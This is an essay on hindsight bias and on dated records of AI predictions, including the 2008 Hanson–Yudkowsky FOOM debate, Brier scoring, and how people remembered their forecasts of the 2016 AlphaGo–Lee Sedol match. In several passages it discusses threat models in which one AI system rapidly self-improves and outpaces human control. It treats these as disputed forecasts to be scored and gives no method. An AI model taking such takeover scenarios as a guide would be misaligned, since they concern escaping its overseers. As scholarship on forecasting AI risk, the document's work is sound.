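# What comments, bets, forecasting questions and grant write-ups from before 2020 show about expectations of AI

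## Hindsight bias and what a dated record can correct

In the two decades before 2020, researchers, economists, bloggers and philanthropists argued in public about how soon machines would match human intelligence and whether the result would be a disaster. Much of that argument survives in dated blog comments, wagers, forecasts on prediction websites and foundations' explanations of their grants. Some of the same people, and many who joined the debate later, now use this material as evidence when they disagree about what each camp had expected of the 2020s.

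Two people who followed AI in 2015 might now remember the fears of that time differently. One remembers that people who feared AI expected a single program to rewrite itself into a superintelligence, and had nothing like a chatbot in mind. The other remembers the same people warning that AI would become very capable and that its makers would struggle to control it, which sounds like a fair description of what followed. Both can be honest, and perhaps they read different authors. But each has also spent a decade watching how things turned out, and psychologists have studied how that affects memory.

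People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. A contemporaneous record is a statement whose wording and date were fixed before anyone knew the outcome. A later reconstruction is an account someone gives afterwards of what they expected or what their view implied. Because of hindsight bias, a contemporaneous record deserves more weight than a later reconstruction, and how much more depends on the size of the bias.

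### Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) described the standard experiment on remembered forecasts in *I Knew It Would Happen*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1975. In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, they gave Israeli university students a list of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States opening a permanent mission in Peking without granting diplomatic recognition. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100%. Another list covered Nixon's trip to Moscow that May.

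Fischhoff and Beyth did not tell the students that their memory would be tested. After each trip, they gave the students the same items in a new order and asked them to write down the same numbers as before. Students who had forgotten a number were asked for the one they would have given just before the trip. On a last sheet, the students said which outcomes had happened, as far as they knew. Just under 120 students answered both before and after. The gap was two weeks for some students. Fischhoff and Beyth put it at three to six months for the rest, though their own dates make it closer to eight months for one batch of mailed questionnaires.

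For outcomes they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been more often than as lower. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after the longer gap. For outcomes they believed had not happened, only 57% erred in the expected direction, a share that chance could easily produce.

Those figures count people and don't show how far each memory moved. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered value. On those lines, students who had first given an outcome a 20% chance remembered giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, and about 20% if they didn't. Some of the points behind the lines rest on five judgments or fewer, so the 61% is better read as "a lot higher" than as a measurement.

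This asymmetry surprised the experimenters, who suspected that it had something to do with the trips themselves, which observers noted mostly for what failed to happen. If it holds more widely, people recalling the AI debate should exaggerate how strongly they had expected capable language models, which arrived, and remember more accurately how strongly they had expected a catastrophe, which has not happened.

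Students who had made no forecast, and only imagined afterwards what they would have said, showed much the same bias. Giving a number therefore did little to help students remember it accurately. A forecast from 2015 can correct its author's memory only if someone rereads it.

### How large the bias is

Later work agrees on the direction of hindsight bias more than on its size, although two pooled estimates are close when put on the same scale. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled earlier studies and called the overall effect small, a correlation of 0.17, which converts to about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means the average judgment made in hindsight is higher than roughly 65% of those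 made in foresight. They also found smaller effects for real events than for almanac questions, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Both findings suggest that the bias is weaker in a dispute about AI than in a typical laboratory quiz.

Replications have had mixed results. They mostly concern a different experiment, which Fischhoff published alone in 1975. In it, one group reads a historical episode with its ending, another reads it without, and both judge how likely the ending was. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12.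 The atlas also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its design and wording are so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may share data.

None of these studies asked people to recall their own forecasts, which is the kind of memory at issue in the AI dispute. Studies that test the same people before and after they learn the outcome seem more reliable. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had 90 people judge short scenarios before and after reading the ending, and told them the second time to ignore it. The average probability they gave the true ending rose from 50% to 63%, an effect of 0.52, compared with 0.36 between separate groups. Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to forecast cases and deaths in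 six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, 175 of them recalled numbers closer to the truth than their original forecasts. The effect was 0.60, on a scale for paired answers that is not exactly comparable with the others. However, a programming error weakens this result. It showed every participant the true figure for every item, so the study could not measure how far recall drifts when people do not know the answer.

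The same participants rated the pandemic as hard to foresee. The contrast was even sharper in another experiment, *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, where recalled expectations moved towards the outcome while ratings of its foreseeability fell. So a person can sincerely say that nobody saw modern AI coming and still misremember their own forecast as closer to what happened than it was.

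The closest parallel to the AI dispute is a study in which experts recalled, several years later, their forecasts of a world-changing event. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, and in 1992 and 1993 Tetlock asked them to recall their answers. On average they remembered a figure 31 percentage points too high. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. The average error was far larger than one would expect from the laboratory averages, even though it was these people's job to understand the subject. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes the study in a passage that also appears in the Slate Star Codex post *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*.

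Retelling may make hindsight bias worse. When Salmen and colleagues questioned their participants again after two weeks, the answers matched what each person had last said about a scenario, biased or unbiased, more closely than what they knew of its ending. A two-week study of 64 volunteers is weak evidence about a ten-year public argument. Still, someone who has described the mood of 2015 in a dozen interviews may now be remembering what they said in them rather than the mood itself.

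Knowing about the bias does not seem to help. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. The practical remedy predates most of the dispute over AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the chief disputants, told readers in *Hindsight bias*, a 2007 blog post, "You have to write down your predictions in advance."

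### Speed and danger

Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, is also a good example of why we should separate expectations about how fast AI would progress from expectations about whether the results would be good or catastrophic. Disputes about the record tend to confuse the two. Here, an optimist is someone who thought catastrophe from advanced AI unlikely, and a pessimist is someone who thought it likely, regardless of how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive.

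Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and looked forward to it, which makes him an optimist who expected fast progress. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that none would pass for human in conversation with a judge. The bet shows that Kapor expected slower progress, but not what he thought about danger. The economist Bryan Caplan made a prepaid bet with Yudkowsky that the world would not end, so he counts as an optimist, but the bet doesn't show how quickly he expected AI to improve.

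Yudkowsky was a pessimist, and in 2008 defended the possibility of FOOM, a fast, local jump in one AI system's ability caused by the system improving itself. FOOM concerns the speed of that jump rather than its date, so one can believe in it and have no idea whether it will happen in 2025 or 2080. Robin Hanson, an economist and Yudkowsky's opponent in that debate, doubted it. Hanson thought that ems, working computer emulations of particular human brains, would probably arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and that the economy would then grow faster than ever before. The label "slow" therefore fits only Hanson's view of AI software, since Hanson expected rapid change overall.

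Readers who don't separate predictions about the speed of AI progress from predictions about its danger can easily credit the wrong people. Rapid progress in language models counts in favour of those who expected it, including Kurzweil, but is weak evidence about catastrophe. A 2026 without catastrophe does not refute a pessimist who never named a date. Speed and danger are still related, because part of the case for pessimism was that a sudden jump in capability would leave no time to correct mistakes. That part is weaker if capability arrives in steps that people can watch. Old texts can help settle how large a part it was.

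### Four kinds of record, five questions

Most of the evidence comes from comments on blogs and forums, public bets, questions on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and funders' written explanations of their grants. These sources differ a good deal in what they can prove, and five questions about each source make the differences clear.

A website's timestamp is usually enough to establish the date of a record, though a copy in an independent archive is better. The text may also have changed since that date. Many sites let authors revise a post years later without changing its original date, and comments do not always survive intact when a blog moves to new software.

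A dated record preserves the exact words of a vague claim but leaves the belief behind them nearly as uncertain as before. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Their chief, Sherman Kent, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. When he asked the team what they had meant by the phrase, which they had all agreed on, one said 80% and another 20%. The story comes from the same Slate Star Codex selection, and a great many old comments about AI have the same problem. Bets and forecasting questions are much more specific because they need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the outcome.

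A dated record may not express the writer's own view. Commenters sometimes play devil's advocate or paraphrase someone else, which is easy to miss when grading old threads in bulk, as researchers have recently begun to do with language models. Metaculus's community prediction combines its users' current forecasts, so it isn't any one person's view. A grant write-up presents an institution's view, and its author had an audience to persuade.

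Bettors who are wrong lose money, though often not much. Funders moved far larger sums, but a grant differs from a bet because someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% may have excellent reason to pay for research that lowers it, and loses nothing extra if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Commenters risked at most their reputations.

Even a record that does well on all five can mislead about a whole camp. People who search old threads today already know what happened, so they tend to notice the comments that now look prescient or foolish. A dated comment can correct the commenter's memory of what they thought, but describing what pessimists in general expected requires a sample chosen without looking at the answers.

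### Scoring a forecast

Where a record does contain a probability, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasters. In the form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, the event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared gap between that number and the forecast, averaged over all the forecasts:

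$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the stated probability and $o_t$ the outcome. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Tetlock's expert on the Soviet Union gave a 20% chance that the Party would lose its monopoly, but later remembered saying 70%. The Party did lose it, so the real forecast scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, which is much worse than always forecasting 50%. The remembered forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, which is rather good.

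Brier scores are much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by some date, another gives 10%, and the date passes without one. They score 0.0001 and 0.01. Both scores are close to a perfect 0, and a tenfold disagreement has changed the result by only about 0.01. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. Given enough questions, Brier scores can therefore show fairly well who is better at forecasting the speed of AI progress, but they can show little about who is better at judging its danger.

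### How AI stood in December 2026

By December 2026, a few large companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sold the strongest general-purpose language models. These programs learn from vast amounts of text and can then take on most tasks a user can describe. The models could also work as agents, carrying out long jobs by themselves, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved some famous open problems in mathematics. No catastrophe of the kind pessimists feared had happened.

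## 2008: the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate and the comments beneath it

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, to debate how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so fast that it far outpaced the rest of the world. Hanson also expected growth to speed up enormously, but thought many people, firms and machines would share in it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages, collects the posts and the two men's own comments, with some newer material.

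On 18 November Hanson wrote that the two agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would have almost no precedent, and that some people should already be working out how to make it "friendly". Their largest disagreement was over whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. In his reply in the book, Yudkowsky objected to getting credit for the idea, which went back to the mathematician I. J. Good, but did not address the number.

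### Yudkowsky's case for FOOM

Yudkowsky argued that the processes behind past improvements had hardly been improved themselves. Natural selection produced animals that had almost no effect on how natural selection works, and scientists built on one another's discoveries with much the same brains that the first farmers had. An AI that understood its own code could change the part of itself that makes improvements, so Yudkowsky thought that past growth rates were a poor guide to what such an AI would do.

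In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December, he put part of the argument as mathematics. If a constant effort produces constant gains, ability $y$ after time $t$ is $y = mt$, a straight line. If the growing ability itself does the work, the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

Yudkowsky thought that a real AI would contain a chain of such loops. Either each improvement would yield too little to produce the next, and progress would peter out, or the AI would go FOOM. An AI would improve at a pace people could follow only if the returns fell within a narrow range between these two cases, which he thought unlikely.

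The equation does not establish this. As a commenter later pointed out, $m$ can take any value, and at 2% a year the formula describes a savings account. Growth becomes infinite in finite time only under stronger assumptions, such as $dy/dt = e^y$, whose solution $y = -\ln(C - t)$ blows up at $t = C$. Yudkowsky mentioned that equation but said he did not mean it literally. His case rests on his judgment that a middle course is improbable. His main evidence for this was that humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees yet can do vastly more.

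In a list of his positions on 11 December, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence was mostly about architecture, and architecture mostly about deep insights. He thought a small pool of programmers could teach the AI at first, and a large pool of electronic data would be enough later. He also wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument. Two of his best-known phrases come from a live debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, where he described a team building "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed, and guessed that a working mind would take "about ten more insights".

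### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to make better tools until they can undercut most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and described the nearest real case he knew. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team to pursue the idea. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools could put a small group ahead of everyone else, this group had an excellent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

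On 15 November, Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied under the next day's post that what mattered was how quickly a competitor's output fed back into the competitor itself. He thought this was why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

Hanson relied on economic history, where he saw long periods of steady growth and a few jumps to a much faster rate, including the arrival of farming and industry. He thought the next jump might leave the economy doubling every week to month. But the leaders in farming and industry had not eliminated everyone else. He attributed this mainly to information leaking to their competitors, and he expected such leaks to continue.

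He also guessed that ems would come first. Trends suggested that they would take "about two to six decades", or until between 2028 and 2068, while most older AI researchers thought that success with hand-written AI was many decades away. He said that evidence of big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence, and he was still saying so in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

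### What the comments add

The book reprints Hanson's and Yudkowsky's comments but leaves out everyone else's, so readers who want the other comments have to go back to the original threads. The text is also slightly edited, which matters to anyone searching for exact words. The book dates Hanson's post *AI Go Foom* 10 November 2008, but the post opens by quoting one he wrote on 18 November, so the printed date must be wrong. One of Yudkowsky's posts is about the "Intelligence Explosion" in the book, but its original web address has "singularity" instead.

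Some of the comments commit their writers to more than the posts do. On 10 December Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He imagined "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point", then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. He had therefore allowed for years of steady progress like that of the 2010s and 2020s, which someone who knew only Hanson's summary might take as a refutation of FOOM. His prediction is also harder to refute because "some number" has no upper limit.

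In a comment beneath another Hanson post, from about the beginning of December, Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. In his list of positions, he claimed only that a well-designed mind would need fewer computing operations than a human brain. Nobody has come close to building a program that meets the desktop estimate, and the leading systems of 2026 need data centres. But Yudkowsky was estimating what is possible, so the lack of such a program after eighteen years is evidence against his estimate but doesn't disprove it.

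In a comment under *Hard Takeoff*, a bystander who signed as "luzr" suspected that the program of a working AI would be fairly small and that people would already have optimised it well. The mind itself would come from a learning process and consist mostly of a vast number of coefficients and connections, as in a neural network, in which an outsider would see no order. This describes a modern language model well. From this prediction, luzr concluded that an AI might be unable to rework its own mind, though it could still build a better successor. It might then face the dilemma that people face now, over whether its creation would be friendly.

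People notice this comment today because it came true. The same thread contains other theories of intelligence that nobody quotes. It also contains a forecast that in another eight years an ordinary processor would be able to run the video game Crysis without a graphics chip.

Phil Goetz, another regular commenter, asked how Yudkowsky could know that a takeoff would take a day and not six months if he could not predict its course in numbers. Goetz thought that people would do all the work of improving the AI at first, possibly for many years. If a FOOM had to wait for an AI able to rewrite an AI textbook, there might be "years or decades of warning". Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate how small a window an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing where the asteroid will go. An AI, he argued, would be either "so slow as to be bottlenecked, or so fast as to be FOOM."

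AI did improve for years at a pace people could follow, as Goetz expected, but that also fits Yudkowsky's "some number of years". Their views differ on whether an AI takes off once it can do AI research well, and Yudkowsky gave a rough marker for that point. On 11 December he wrote that a mind able to write its own textbooks of AI theory would have reached the critical point, probably well before then. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and none had pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. One could fairly argue that they had reached the marker and no FOOM had followed. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer, also consistently with his words, that no AI had yet taken over its whole chain of design, because people still ran the laboratories and built the chips.

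### Who claimed to have won

By the 2020s the debate had become famous among people who follow the subject. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares its standing to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates. By then machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's ems look less likely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had become the leading defender of gradual change.

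In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky claimed that later events had fit his side of the debate better than Hanson's. Christiano was pressing him at the time to name anything they could bet on.

Yudkowsky claimed more specifically, in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, because Hanson thought each skill would need its own training. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and still manage to design cars. He concluded that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was.

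This is a later reconstruction. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reports searching the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" without finding the argument. Yudkowsky may still have made it in conversation. He did make a related claim in writing, that an AI with roughly human ability in biology research would need a whole mind behind it, one that could learn many other jobs. The post called it too early to judge this, because no AI could then plan far ahead. The claim looks better now that the agents which carry out day-long jobs are general-purpose models.

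### The 2023 scoring

For each claim in the book, the scorer asked whether a follower of Hanson or a follower of Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by later events. The table gives the main results.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Scorer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or ems? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
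| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between AI projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |
| Does an AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Much less than the right architecture | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
| How many insights does AI need? | A few large ones | Many, mostly small | Hanson, on one reading |

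The scorer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, and that one could reasonably argue for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Much of the evidence comes from after 2008. The guess about ten insights dates from 2011, as does Hanson's clearest statement that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. The table therefore compares views that the two men developed over five years, and is less reliable as a guide to what either expected in 2008.

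Commenters on LessWrong accepted some verdicts and disputed others. Several thought the scorer had made Hanson sound too modern. The scorer counted the vast amount of human writing that goes into language models as support for Hanson's emphasis on "content". But when Hanson praised Cyc, he was endorsing a system in which people enter knowledge by hand until it knows enough to read and learn for itself. One commenter had the impression that Hanson's outlook implied deep learning could not work at all. If that is right, Hanson was badly wrong about how machines would acquire human knowledge, although he was correct that it would be important.

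Another commenter reversed the scorer's verdict on the exchange of learned content, judging that Yudkowsky had been right, and thought Hanson had been right about human knowledge, which the scorer had left open. The scorer also thought that Yudkowsky had been quite wrong to rank algorithms so far above computing power. A critic replied that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the following decade's papers than with its chips. Nobody can test that, but the success of very large models is much more surprising if a human-level mind fits on an old desktop, so the scorer seems right on this claim.

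The scorer wrote that Hanson put the chance of "AI doom" below 1%, and commenters objected that this depends on what counts as doom. One recalled Hanson giving about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Another pointed out that he might welcome a future that Yudkowsky would call a catastrophe. The post now contains a note about the difference. Hanson's 2008 figure of "less than 1%" was for a single AI suddenly becoming superpowerful, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

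### One claim, two readings

Two careful readers can reach opposite verdicts on the dispute over whether AIs could exchange what they know. In December 2008 Yudkowsky imagined two AIs with the same design, each seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, and then, he wrote, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language." He thought AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. He had seen so many incompatible designs at conferences that he found it hard to imagine any two of them trading what they knew.

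Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a "dizzying variety" and then settle on a few standard forms. For example, early cars ran on steam as well as petrol, and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. He expected AI projects to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

Yudkowsky's claim can be read as a prediction that one project would find it hard to use what another project's AI had learned. On this reading he was wrong. Most of the field settled on one kind of neural network, the Transformer, which the scorer called an example of exactly the convergence Hanson had predicted. Engineers routinely take a network someone else has trained and adapt it to a new task, and they can connect a language model to a vision model with modest extra training.

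One can also read it as a claim about the machines: two AIs that have learned separately cannot pass their knowledge directly to each other. Yudkowsky does much better on this reading. Commenters pointed out that if one language model has learned a fact and another has not, no simple operation on their internal numbers will transfer it. Engineers can merge two models by averaging those numbers, but generally only if the models shared a starting point and their early training. The usual way to transfer knowledge is to train one model on text the other has written. Whether that counts as exchanging "cognitive content" is a further question, and a pressing one now that AI agents can write to each other in English.

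Suppose Yudkowsky had given his claim a probability of 90%. A judge who read it as a claim about projects would call it false, giving Yudkowsky a Brier score of (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, which is very poor. A judge who read it as a claim about direct transfer between machines would call it true, and the score would be (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. The score would depend more on the judge's reading than on Yudkowsky's skill at forecasting.

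The context favours the reading about projects, because Yudkowsky brought up the apple to show that an AI's gains would stay with that AI, as a local FOOM requires. Gains in AI have spread quickly from one company to another, which is a good reason to prefer Hanson's view here. But Yudkowsky predicted only that improvements would stay put if a takeoff happened in a world like that of 2008, where projects had incompatible designs. That later changed, so strictly speaking the prediction was never tested.

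### Where the record runs out

Much of the debate is still hard to check against outcomes. Yudkowsky admitted on 18 November 2008 that it had "never occurred to" him that his view should produce quantitative predictions, and he defended making only loose, qualitative ones about something so new. Hanson was more willing to give numbers, but they are not much help yet. His range for ems does not begin until 2028. In a comment the same day, he gave a chance of one-quarter to one-half that the historical series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before, which could take a century to find out. His less than 1% and Yudkowsky's supposed 10% or more had no deadline. Apart from a few wagers, such as one in 2008 at $10 against $1,000, hardly anyone wrote down terms that an outsider could use to judge who was right.

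The scorer in 2023 complained that it was painful to find clear predictions in 700 pages. A reviewer of the scoring was harsher, writing of claims whose outcome people still dispute that "it might have been astrology the whole time." That goes too far, because the verdicts on Cyc and on the spread of improvements are fairly secure. But for most of the other claims, someone who already knows what happened has to decide what the words meant, and hindsight can affect that decision as easily as memory.

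Readers can still use the original text to correct mistakes about what someone said. Christiano once gave two examples of what Yudkowsky had said about how science works. One was "incorrectly predicting" that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they later found. The other was expressing the view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. In 2025 a forum writer reported that Christiano had called the small-group view a failed prediction. A reader checked the original sentence and pointed out that "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs prediction.

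Christiano did think the view had aged badly. He wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even more improbable than it had during the debate. But he also doubted that Yudkowsky had made predictions precise enough to score. The forum writer agreed to change the wording to say that Christiano offered the small-group view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment, and was still confident that Christiano had meant at least that. The book page Christiano cited for the view comes from the 2011 Jane Street debate, though he added that Yudkowsky had said the same in many places.

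## 2015 and 2016: forecasts of the Go match and how they were remembered

Hardly any claim in the 2008 debate came with a deadline. The March 2016 Go match between a computer program and one of the world's strongest players had fixed dates, and hundreds of people gave a probability for its result beforehand. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, whom Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had singled out for their accuracy, had given the program about a 20% chance of winning. A reader looked up the old forecasts, which were still online, and found that the crowd's forecast had been 65%.

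### A decade away, then five months

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. The game has far too many positions for a program to search the way chess programs do, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. They hold ranks called dan, with one scale for amateurs and another, from 1 to 9, for professionals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had lately improved by about one amateur dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade", or around 2024. This is good evidence that the 2016 win came sooner than the trend suggested, but weaker evidence of what Bostrom expected, because he assumed the trend would continue only for the sake of the estimate and gave no probability for any earlier year.

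Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had made a similar estimate in *Wired*. After the match, Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) said the win came a decade earlier than many had predicted. But one commentator pointed out in 2016 that nobody seemed to have surveyed experts rigorously, and that several people had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before the news broke.

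The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015. An AI had already done this in private that October, when AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, along with a match in March against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional from South Korea, for a prize of $1 million.

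Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook the same day that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before advanced AI, and that this result was one. He did not count Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov or self-driving cars as such signs. He repeated the 5–0 score in capitals and wrote that the result had come at least ten years ahead of the trend.

Some people who were impressed by the January news still expected AlphaGo to lose in March. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist behind the program that solved draughts, told Scientific American that he would put his money on the human, though a win for the computer within a year or two was quite possible. Deep Blue and its predecessors had needed eight years to get from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. One member of a forum for Go players voted for Lee to win 4–1 in the poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who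 will win?*, but allowed that five months of training might close the gap.

The forecasting crowds, by contrast, favored AlphaGo. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February on a public site where anyone can forecast, and drew 571 people, compared with about 160 for an ordinary question. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance, which had barely changed since early February. Metaculus users gave it 64% on that site's own question about the match. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game, on 13 March.

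### The 20% that Yudkowsky remembered

Yudkowsky's 2021 recollection comes from a written discussion in which Christiano was pressing him for something to bet on. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked where Yudkowsky would disagree with the superforecasters before the very end. He answered that they had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee and that he had not disagreed at the time. He became nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on it. Later he said that superforecasters "did already suck once in my observation", and that he had bet with them and then changed his mind.

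Christiano held that one can forecast AI quite well by extending trends. Yudkowsky needed the example because he was arguing that sudden advances surprise people who reason this way. A 20% forecast for something that then happened is a clear example of such a surprise, but a 65% forecast is not.

Because AlphaGo won, a forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, and a forecast of 65% scores about 0.12. In betting terms, 20% means odds of 1 to 4 on AlphaGo and 65% means odds of 13 to 7. Dividing one by the other,

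$$\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.20/0.80} \approx 7.4,$$

so the recorded odds were more than seven times the remembered ones.

The reader who found the figures called the claim false, but allowed that Yudkowsky might have had another source in mind. The reader added that if superforecasters had been right about AlphaGo and Yudkowsky had been wrong, people should trust superforecasters a little more and Yudkowsky a little less.

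Yudkowsky replied that neither site restricted its questions to superforecasters, and that he remembered superforecasters giving around 20%. He said he would be surprised if his memory were that bad, since he had bet his own money on the match and advised others to do the same. He linked to one comment as an example and said he might have read it at the time, though this could be a false memory.

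The comment, on Good Judgment Open, is by a superforecaster who first gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning and later lowered it to 5%. They put the chance of Lee winning 5–0 at 65% to 75%. The match was among the five questions they felt surest about, out of about fifty they were forecasting. They argued that Fan would be very lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet had beaten AlphaGo twice in informal games, which were separate from the formal match he lost 5–0. They also relied on the professional Myungwan Kim, who thought that AlphaGo had trouble timing its moves and would stop improving if it played mostly against itself. Chess computers had taken nine years to get from beating an international master to beating Kasparov, so five months seemed to the superforecaster far too short for AlphaGo to make a similar advance.

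Another user disagreed, with an argument that looks very good now. DeepMind had chosen the date and put up the prize, so it could have waited until April or May if its chances were only 5%. The superforecaster didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions.

This record from the time shows a superforecaster being badly wrong, and it supports Yudkowsky to that extent, but it is not a source for the 20% figure. It also gives two reasons not to treat its author as typical. The user who pushed back mentioned other people on the site who had forecast 60% or more, and the superforecaster told that user not to copy the forecast because the superforecaster's own recent scores had been "awful" compared with the consensus.

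The superforecasters' view as a group is still unknown. Averaging the forecasts they made on the question before 9 March would show it, but nobody in the 2021 exchange did this. Their average could have been near 20% even with the whole crowd at 65%, because superforecasters were a small part of the 571. It would be odd, though, for the most accurate forecasters to be so much further from the truth than everyone else. The reader accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a subset, and noticed that a fairly large share of individual forecasters on Metaculus had said 20%, while more than 80% had said something higher. Someone browsing individual forecasts could therefore have seen many at 20% even if the crowd forecast was never that low.

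### What the lost bet establishes

On 17 January 2017 Yudkowsky commented on Caplan's post announcing their bet on the end of the world. He wrote that he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 and lost both, one against AlphaGo beating Lee and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. He said he had been "betting with the GJP [Good Judgment Project] superforecasters in both cases". Nobody in the later exchange over the 20% seems to have cited this comment.

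The comment came ten months after the event, so it is a later reconstruction of what he expected in early 2016. It is a good one, though, because he wrote it fairly soon afterwards, volunteered an embarrassing loss in a joke about how bad he was at betting, and had no argument with Christiano to win. The bet was therefore very likely real, and by 2021 he had very likely believed for years that the superforecasters were on his side. He did not invent the story in 2021, however the 20% came to be wrong.

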